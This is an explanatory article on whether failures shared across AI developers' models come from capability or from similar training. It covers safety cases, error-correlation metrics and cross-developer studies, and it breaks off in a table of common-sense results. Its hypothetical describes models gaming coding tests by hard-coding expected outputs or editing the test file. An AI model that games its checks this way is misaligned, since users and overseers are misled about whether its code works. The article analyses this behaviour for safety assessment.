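# Do AI models from different developers fail alike because they are capable or because they are trained alike?

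## What does a failure in one developer's model say about another's?

Large language models learn to write text and computer code from very large collections of examples. A fairly small number of developers (the organisations that train models) produce the most capable ones. Researchers often find the same kind of failure in models from two or more developers. These shared failures may occur because the models have reached a similar level of ability, or because their developers trained them in similar ways. The reason affects how much people can infer about one developer's model from a failure in another's.

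In a hypothetical case, developer A's model has been writing and repairing software for paying customers for eight months. A released the model based on a safety case and hasn't changed the model since. Developers B and C then release new models of about the same ability, and outside testers find that both game the tests that grade their code. When a user asks for a function that passes a set of checks, B's model sometimes writes a program that recognises the inputs in those checks, returns the expected answers and does nothing useful with any other input. C's model sometimes edits the file that holds the checks. Does any of this count against A's model?

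A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a definition that draws on safety engineering and requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

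Suppose A claims that customers can use its model's code after ordinary review, and its main evidence is a high pass rate on coding tests. This argument depends on a high pass rate reflecting working code, which B's and C's models show isn't always true. If A's model does the same thing as theirs, its scores are inflated and part of A's evidence is weaker than A thought. The news could therefore weaken the safety case even though A's model hasn't changed.

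A should test its own model rather than speculate, but finding no failure would settle less than A might hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that since January 2025 it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A also cannot build a careful new test for every failure reported in any model, so it needs some reason to expect a particular failure in its own.

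### Capability, training or coincidence

If the capability explanation is right, models this good at writing code tend to game tests, whoever made them. A's model is about as good at it as B's and C's, so A should expect its model to game tests too.

If the training explanation is right, B and C both used a training step that produces the behaviour. Perhaps each rewarded its model whenever a program passed automatic tests, and the tests were loose enough that a fake sometimes passed. A may have used the same step, a stricter version, or neither.

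The two failures may also be unrelated accidents, in which case A could learn very little from them. For example, B may have had a faulty grading program in a single training run, and C may have bought a bad batch of example code. "Gaming the tests" is a broad label that covers acts as different as hard-coding an answer and editing a test file. Testers also look for many failures in many models and tend to publish what they find, so some apparent matches will turn up by chance.

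The capability and training explanations can both be partly right. A loose test rewards a fake only if the model can come up with one, so the behaviour might need both the ability and the training step.

### How a developer makes a model

B and C might have parts of their training recipes in common. A training recipe is the data, objectives, training stages and settings that a developer uses to produce a model. Two published recipes give a fair idea of current practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

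Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. DeepSeek-V4's collection of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents contains more than 32 trillion. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text but has had little practice answering requests. All later training is called post-training.

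The developer next collects requests paired with good answers and fine-tunes the model to produce answers like them. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it replies was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million such examples.

For questions with no single right answer to copy, developers have relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, people rank several answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers vary this method a good deal. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing the usual reward model with the language model itself, which grades answers against written criteria, with only a small amount of human annotation. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned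 from pairs of better and worse answers without human rankings. A large model wrote the better answer in each pair, and a much smaller model wrote the worse one.

Reasoning reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model when its worked solution passes an automatic check. In mathematics, the check may compare the final answer with the known one. In programming, the developer runs the code against test cases. If models fail alike because they are trained alike, this stage is the most plausible cause, because it rewards passing the check, and a program can pass a poor check without doing what the user wanted.

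Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, and it can enter at any of these stages. The teacher may come from the same developer. DeepSeek, for example, trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distils them into a single model. Ettinger and colleagues instead used other developers' models, taking most of their fine-tuning answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For one large set of programming problems, they kept only the answers that passed test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also included some worked reasoning and instructions in the second of the three stages of base-model training, so a base model may have been trained on such material too.

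Lineage is the descent of one model from another, through shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or through training on its outputs, and it can quickly become complicated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the smaller Olmo 3 models stage by stage. The version that gives short, direct answers starts from the weights of the reasoning version after fine-tuning, then trains on further examples drawn in part from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It has ancestors at Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mentioned other developers so that their model would not pick up the wrong name. If a teacher model had a habit of writing code just to pass the tests, that would be much harder to search for than a name, and a filter that keeps whatever passes the tests would let it through.

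Arguments about shared failures often group models by family, which is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under broadly the same recipe. Olmo 3, for example, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). DeepSeek-V4 comes as Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and the two share most of their training setup.

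A capability tier is a group of models with roughly equal scores on broad tests of ability, and it usually includes models from more than one family. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash, at its highest reasoning effort, performs about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. On that measure, models from three developers share a tier. The grouping is rough because it depends on the choice of tests. Flash falls behind DeepSeek's Pro model on factual knowledge and on the harder tasks that require acting over many steps.

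A model's tier doesn't depend on size alone either, since a developer can also raise it by changing how the model is built and trained. The Flash base model has less than half as many parameters as the base model of DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 but beats it on most tests. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this to changes in architecture, data and training.

### Why the two explanations predict the same thing

That last point makes B's and C's failures hard to interpret. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more years of lessons. Age is the confounder, and anyone who looked only at shoe sizes and reading scores could easily conclude that big feet help children read.

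In the invented case, capability corresponds to shoe size, test gaming to reading, and the training step to age. Reasoning RL makes models better at code, which lifts them into a higher tier, and it may separately teach them to game tests. If it does, observers will find gaming among the most capable models and little among less capable ones, which is also what they would find if capability alone caused the gaming.

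Capability and shared training methods tend to overlap in general, not only in this example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. The developers with the highest scores therefore tend to be those that have adopted the newest common methods. B and C are at the top of the field, so they probably use those methods. Finding that both their models game tests is about as likely whether the cause is capability or shared training, so it gives A almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

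Unlike shoe size, which cannot help anyone read, greater capability might help a model find a way round a test. Reasoning RL could therefore lead to gaming *by* making the model more capable. If so, the capability explanation would be correct. Reasoning RL would be only one way to produce the ability that causes gaming, and any other training that reached the same scores would lead to gaming too.

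A would therefore like to see a model with B's ability that never went through the suspect step, or one that went through the step and stayed weak. Models of the first kind are hard to find at the top of the field, which also limits what researchers can learn from existing models using causal diagrams and regression.

The problem is harder because A has records of its own training but knows little about how other developers train their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited, partly because developers protect trade secrets. A may also be unsure which other models its own model has learned from, since web text now includes a great deal of writing by other models, and a purchased dataset may not record who or what wrote the answers.

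### What A should do differently on each answer

The case also includes two more developers, D and E. D sells a small, weak model that went through reasoning RL with loosely written tests. E's model is as capable as B's, but mainly because of better pretraining data and examples written by people, with no reward for passing tests. If capability caused the failures, A's and E's models are suspect and D's is probably fine for now. If the training step caused them, D's model is suspect despite being weak, E's is not, and A's may be, depending on its records. If B's and C's failures were separate accidents, no other developer's model is under much suspicion.

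Regulators already ask developers for a judgement of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models on the EU market. Signatories must update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for calling the risks acceptable has become materially weaker. The chapter gives the example of a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model". A model counts as similar if its capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) are materially similar, regardless of how it was trained.

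This standard is hard for A to apply. A can compare capabilities using published scores, but it is still trying to find out whether its model shares the propensity of B's model to game tests. Without knowing how B's model developed that propensity, A has little evidence besides the scores.

The answer also changes what A should retest. If capability causes the failure, A should retest every model it has at or above this tier, and do so again whenever one of them gains ability, including from new tools or more computing time without further training. If training causes it, A can start by searching its records for runs that rewarded passing tests and reading a sample of the programs that earned the reward. It can then retest every model, however small, that came out of those runs or learned from their outputs.

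The cause also affects how A can fix the problem. If a loose reward produced the gaming, A can tighten the tests or drop the step, train again, and expect the behaviour to go away. If capability produced it, fixing that one step will probably not be enough, and A will have to rely on protections outside the model, such as tests the model never sees and people who read its code. If A wrongly blames the training step and finds that it never used that step, it will leave its model alone, and customers will go on trusting code that only looks as if it works. If A wrongly blames capability, it may spend years guarding against a fault that one more round of training would have removed.

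## How is the similarity of two models' failures measured?

If two developers' models both game tests, they might do it equally often, on the same tasks, or by the same method, such as writing the expected answers into the program. A pair of models can match in one of these ways and not in the others.

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to see whether two models fail alike, because each mistake is a choice of one particular wrong option. The invented results below show four models' answers to six questions, with mistakes in bold.

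| Question | Correct answer | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | **c** | a | **b** |
| 2 | c | c | **b** | c | **d** |
| 3 | b | **d** | b | **a** | **d** |
| 4 | d | **a** | d | **c** | **a** |
| 5 | a | a | a | a | a |
| 6 | b | b | b | b | b |

Models W, X and Y each get two questions wrong, so they fail at the same rate. X and W get different questions wrong. Y gets the same questions wrong as W but never picks the same wrong option. Z scores much worse than W but picks the same wrong option as W on both questions W gets wrong.

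Similar overall failure rates are the weakest evidence that two models' failures have a common cause. Models in the same capability tier have similar scores by definition, so their failure rates will be similar whatever caused their mistakes. Failing on the same items is better evidence. Two models' failures are correlated if they fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. Giving the same wrong answer can be even better evidence, if there were many wrong answers to choose from.

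### Allowing for chance

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It misleads because accurate models match mostly by both being right. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models that are each 50% accurate would match on only 50%. By this measure, models would seem to become more alike as they improve, even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

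Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this problem when they compared the mistakes of image-recognition networks with those of people. Their measure, error consistency, adapts a standard statistic for agreement between two human raters, Cohen's kappa:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Observed overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected overlap is the share that unrelated mistakes would produce, which is 0.82 for the two models with 90% accuracy. If their observed overlap is 0.90, then k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. On a test of 100 questions, both models would be right on 85, only one would be right on 10, and both would be wrong on 5, compared with 1 expected by chance.

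Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret k for two equally accurate models as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap, if the rest were independent. For example, a k of 0.44 corresponds to copying 44% of the results.

That reading is wrong when the models' accuracies differ. Z fails on every question that W fails on, but k for the pair is only 0.40, the highest value possible given their scores. If only one model makes mistakes, k is 0 however many it makes. If neither makes any, the formula divides by zero. The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and wider for models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

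Even a high and precise k doesn't show that two models work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different steps but return the same result.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Y and W have a k of 1, the maximum, although they never give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, instead look only at the questions that both models get wrong:

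agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

Y now scores 0 against W, and Z scores 1. The measure needs a baseline because models that pick wrong options at random will sometimes pick the same one. With four options, three of them wrong, they match a third of the time. For a test with 3 to 10 options per question, Kim and colleagues calculated a baseline of 0.127. Nearly all the pairs they tested scored above these baselines.

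This measure does not account for how often the two models fail together, so a pair that shares three mistakes in a thousand questions can score 1. It also treats all wrong answers as equally likely. Suppose a question asks for 17 × 24 and offers 408, 398, 12 and 9,000. Two unrelated models that each make a small slip will probably both choose 398. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that some questions are harder than others.

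Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep the form of error consistency but count different wrong answers as disagreement. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), also uses the probability that a model gives to every option, where error consistency uses only its top choice:

observed agreement = average over questions of (p₁ × p₂, added up over the options)

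chance agreement = P₁ × P₂ + (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. Observed agreement is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random using its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

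Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. On the first question, the models give the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, so both are right. On the second, they give it 0.2 and 0.4, so both are wrong. Because the models are right and wrong on the same questions, error consistency is 1. For CAPA, observed agreement is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, an average of 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51. CAPA is only 0.21, because neither model was very confident in its answers.

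Where the probabilities are not available, a researcher can treat each model's chosen option as certain. With that simplification, the measures give these values for the invented models:

| Similarity to W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | no value | 0 | 1 |
| CAPA | −0.29 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

By error consistency, Y is the model most like W. By the other two measures it is Z.

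CAPA mixes agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones. It also counts uncertainty as disagreement. A model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.7 on every question would score 0 against an exact copy of itself. Finally, CAPA treats all wrong options as equally attractive, so it overstates the similarity of two models that both choose 398.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to allow for answers like 398. Each of their 38 models answers every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. They then calculate:

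wrong-answer agreement = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

expected agreement = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. If the models fail independently, the fraction is the chance that both are wrong when at least one is. The factor h is how often two wrong answers to the same question match among the other 36 models. If those models also tend to answer 398, h goes up and so does the expected agreement. The final score corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency.

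Suppose the two models at 90% in the earlier example always repeat their answers, and there are 5 questions that both get wrong and 10 that only one gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 4 of the 5, their agreement is 4/15, or 0.27. If the other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, expected agreement is 0.03 and the corrected score is 0.24. If the pair coincides on only 3 of the 5, which matches the 60% typical of the other models, the score is still 0.17 because the two models fail on the same questions more often than chance. Tieman and Markou say that their measure combines failing together with choosing the same wrong answer. It corrects for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder than others.

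The correction also limits what the measure can show about shared training. Every model may give the same wrong answer because that answer is nearly right, or because every developer trained on the same mistaken web pages. The baseline subtracts the effect in both cases. A low score therefore cannot rule out shared training, since the measure only detects what two models have in common beyond what all the tested models share.

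### Matches that the test creates

Some apparent similarity comes from how researchers run a test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that tend to be answered right or wrong together. Such groups might reveal missing knowledge, since a model that never learned a piece of chemistry should fail every question that needs it. Ali recorded which answers were right, correlated the questions with one another, and checked whether any group was more strongly correlated than expected from noise.

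The check began with single models answering the same questions many times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so no groups should appear. None appeared in 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, the number that sets the random draws a model uses to choose its words. Groups did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a seed. The same random numbers could then push the model towards "B" on many questions at once, so the questions whose correct answer was "B" came out right together. Groups also appeared in two runs where all the questions in a pass shared a prompt containing five worked examples. In one of those runs, Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the examples.

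Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models. After overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it seemed to know the answer to any question whose correct option was "A". When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern depended mostly on the letters and barely on the questions. With that one model removed, the pattern was no stronger than differences in skill could explain, although a smaller excess over that level remained elsewhere in the data.

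Counting a question as correct only when a model got it right in all four arrangements removes most of the benefit of guessing a favourite letter. A marginal excess remained under this stricter rule, and later checks traced it to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicate models, including Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The study used fairly small models and one set of questions, so letter preference may matter less among the most capable models. It is still easy to check for, and two models from different developers that both guess "A" would show high wrong-answer agreement without sharing any mistaken belief.

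Differences in prompts can also make models' errors look more alike than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates made by teams of models. Two teammates' errors appeared to correlate at up to 0.65 because some models' runs had used different versions of the prompt, and each version affected teammates' answers in the same way. Measuring each error against the average for its own run reduced the correlation to between −0.01 and 0.03.

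### Why agents are harder to compare

B's and C's models work as agents, taking many steps and using tools such as a file editor. Tests of agents have far fewer items than tests of knowledge. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 14,042 questions, while *AM-Bench* (2026) tests ten models for misaligned behaviour in 35 scenarios. Average rates of that behaviour ranged from near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Error consistency between two models with such different rates would be close to 0 whatever they had in common.

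Two models with equally low rates are not much easier to compare. Suppose B's and C's models each game the tests on 4 tasks out of 400. Then k is about −0.01 if they have none of those tasks in common, and 0.24 if they have just one.

Running each task only once adds more noise. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points out that a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions. Even two copies of one model could therefore seem to fail on different tasks. Repeated runs give a failure rate for each scenario, which is better to compare, but a hundred runs of 35 scenarios still cover only 35 situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reduces the randomness by having each model produce its most probable output. That makes results easier to reproduce but could hide anything a model does only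 occasionally.

Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same kind. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two experienced people independently sorted 200 records of agents' runs into 12 kinds of failure. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge reached 0.51 against the reference labels and then labeled 6,028 runs. If a judge often confuses two kinds of failure, models that differ in which of the two they show will look alike.

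The benchmark of constraint violations uses four judge models from four developers, and none scores its own runs. They rate severity from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a violation. The scale moves from negligent to intentional at 3, so two models could take the same steps and fall on opposite sides of that line because one explained its reasons and the other didn't. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and these judges may share blind spots, which is the kind of similarity that a comparison of failures is meant to detect.

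Two models can have the same failure rate but behave differently. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) counts a run as misaligned if it ends in a specified harmful action. Some agents take other harmful steps to prepare for that action, while others go straight to it, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them. It also leaves out runs in which an agent takes the preparatory steps but never the final action.

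Measured similarity also depends on how broad the failure labels are. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tests eight models on 100 research tasks and finds overclaiming in 78% of the 800 runs. With a label that broad, almost any two models will share the failure. In the same paper, another pattern appears in 63% of runs if only clear cases count, and in 79% if doubtful ones do too. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorts 961 failures both into eight fixed categories and by narrower descriptions drawn from the failures, and finds that the fixed categories lump distinct failures together.

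The failures of B's and C's models match under the label "gaming the tests" but not under "editing the test file", so a researcher who chooses the label after reading the transcripts can get either result.

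## What have comparisons across developers found?

Models from different developers give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance, and more accurate models usually show this tendency more strongly. Researchers have found the cause harder to explain. When they test agents on behaviour closer to that of B's and C's models, they find large differences between developers as well as shared failures.

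### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues compared models on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, supplied results for 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard supplied results for 71 models, many of them proprietary, from 15 companies on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

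They also asked 20 models to score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and treated the gap between a model's score and a human's as the model's error. They ran a regression on each dataset to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models goes with higher agreement when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
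| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (may be chance) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Accuracy of one model | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Accuracy of the other | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| The two accuracies multiplied | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The starting value is the predicted agreement between two models of average accuracy that share none of the features. For the résumés, agreement means the correlation between the two models' errors, and accuracy means how closely a model's scores follow human scores.

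The figures for architecture (0.076) and accuracy (0.014) are on different scales, so they don't show that architecture matters five times as much. Two models either share an architecture or don't, and sharing one adds 7.6 percentage points. The accuracy figures give the change for each standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread. Two Hugging Face models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy should agree about 5 points more than two average ones. On Helm, the difference is about 14 points.

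The multiplied term is positive when both models are above average in accuracy and also when both are below it. On Hugging Face, it nearly cancels the penalty for low accuracy, so two models that are each one standard deviation below average should agree only 0.4 points less than an average pair. Agreement there therefore seems to depend on similar accuracy as well as high accuracy. On Helm, two such models should agree 8 points less than an average pair, which is a clearer sign that agreement rises with capability.

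Kim and colleagues could not include architecture in the Helm regression because developers of proprietary models often keep it secret. They did include it in the Hugging Face regression, and its coefficient was sizeable. Many Hugging Face models are fine-tuned versions of someone else's base model, so two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same weights. Some of the apparent effect of accuracy in the Helm regression may come from shared architecture or training.

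Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of their joint errors, which Kim and colleagues attribute to one being built on the other. Capability is a poor explanation for near-perfect agreement on thousands of errors, yet the regression treats Google's and Writer's models as coming from unrelated companies.

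### Does similarity rise with capability?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 openly released models into five bands by accuracy. They calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in the same band. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, as well as within every MMLU-Pro subject and most of the reasoning tasks.

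CAPA counts uncertainty as disagreement, so it could rise because stronger models are more confident. Confidence doesn't explain the whole trend, since Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they treated each model's top choice as certain, and again when they used error consistency. A measure that compares the models' full sets of probabilities showed no clear trend.

Leaving out pairs of models from the same developer removes shared lineage within a company but not distillation between companies. The list also includes Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, whose name suggests that it descends from a Mistral AI model. Any comparison between it and Mistral AI's own models still counts as a comparison between developers.

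Goel and colleagues then tested whether question difficulty could explain the similarity. The best models fail mostly on hard questions, which might lead all models to the same wrong answer. They grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase on the hardest questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation. However, they averaged over all five bands of model accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether stronger models are still more alike on questions of equal difficulty.

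Instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, made a bigger difference. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released two versions of its Falcon3 model with 7 billion parameters. One uses the transformer architecture, like most language models, and the other uses an alternative called Mamba. Goel and colleagues compared them with each other and with models of similar size and accuracy from Meta and Mistral AI. The table gives the CAPA for each pair.

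| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons were the most alike despite their different architectures. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer was more like Meta's and Mistral AI's models than like the other Falcon. The models had similar accuracy, so differences in capability can't easily explain this, but similar post-training could. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one family and because tuning that only made the models more confident in answers they already shared would also raise CAPA.

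Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer that it would have given too.

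### Models that write alike

Tieman and Markou found that whether two equally capable models fail alike depends, at least a little, on what else they have in common, which suggests that capability isn't the only reason for shared failures. They had each of 38 models write 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used file compression to measure how similar any two models' replies were. A compression program saves space by reusing patterns that appeared earlier, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove the effect of how often each character appears, they repeated the measurement on scrambled replies and subtracted the similarity they found there.

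They then tested whether this distance predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, as measured by the chance-corrected score described earlier. Among the 703 pairs, those that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and those that wrote least alike averaged 0.086.

Some of that gap could reflect capability, so the analysis controlled for each pair's average accuracy and for the difference between the two models' accuracies. It also controlled for how similar the replies were in meaning. The remaining rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval excluded zero on only four.

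At a given level of capability, models that write alike are somewhat more likely to fail alike, which is evidence that something besides capability contributes. The effect depends on the scrambling step. Without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou describe the distance as an estimate of differences in the process that generates a model's text, but they inferred it from the text, not from training records. Two models might write alike because one learned from the other, because their developers bought similar data, or because they ran with similar settings. The result doesn't show which of these leads to shared failures.

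### Overlap that depends on the baseline

Some of the most striking figures look weaker when compared with the baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability for "yes" minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. The average barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

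The calculation could produce much of that correlation, because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. If two forecasters chose their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the answers were "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro also didn't control for capability.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro lists overlapping web text, human-feedback training and similar architectures as possible reasons for the models' similarity, but did not try to separate their effects.

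A similar problem affects a well-known result about open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers averaged 0.82 with those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o's. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those were mostly answers to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues caution that they only give a sense of the scale.

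In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method used to sort the ideas. The low end of the similarity range between models is therefore about typical for answers with different ideas.

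Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs also scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers repetitive. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some real effect remains. But the original study's figure, 61%, comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about similarity between developers.

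The metaphors themselves are better evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original project's data from 43 other models, 90% of the answers did. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so the models may have learned it from human writing. Neither study has a usable set of human answers, so neither can show whether the models are more uniform than people.

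### Failures of common sense

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models advise a person who wants their car washed to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests, each containing a hidden impossibility and some distracting numbers, and gave them to 12 models. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not carry on as though the plan could work.

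| Developer | Model | Traps avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 27.1% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% |
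| ByteDance | Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% |

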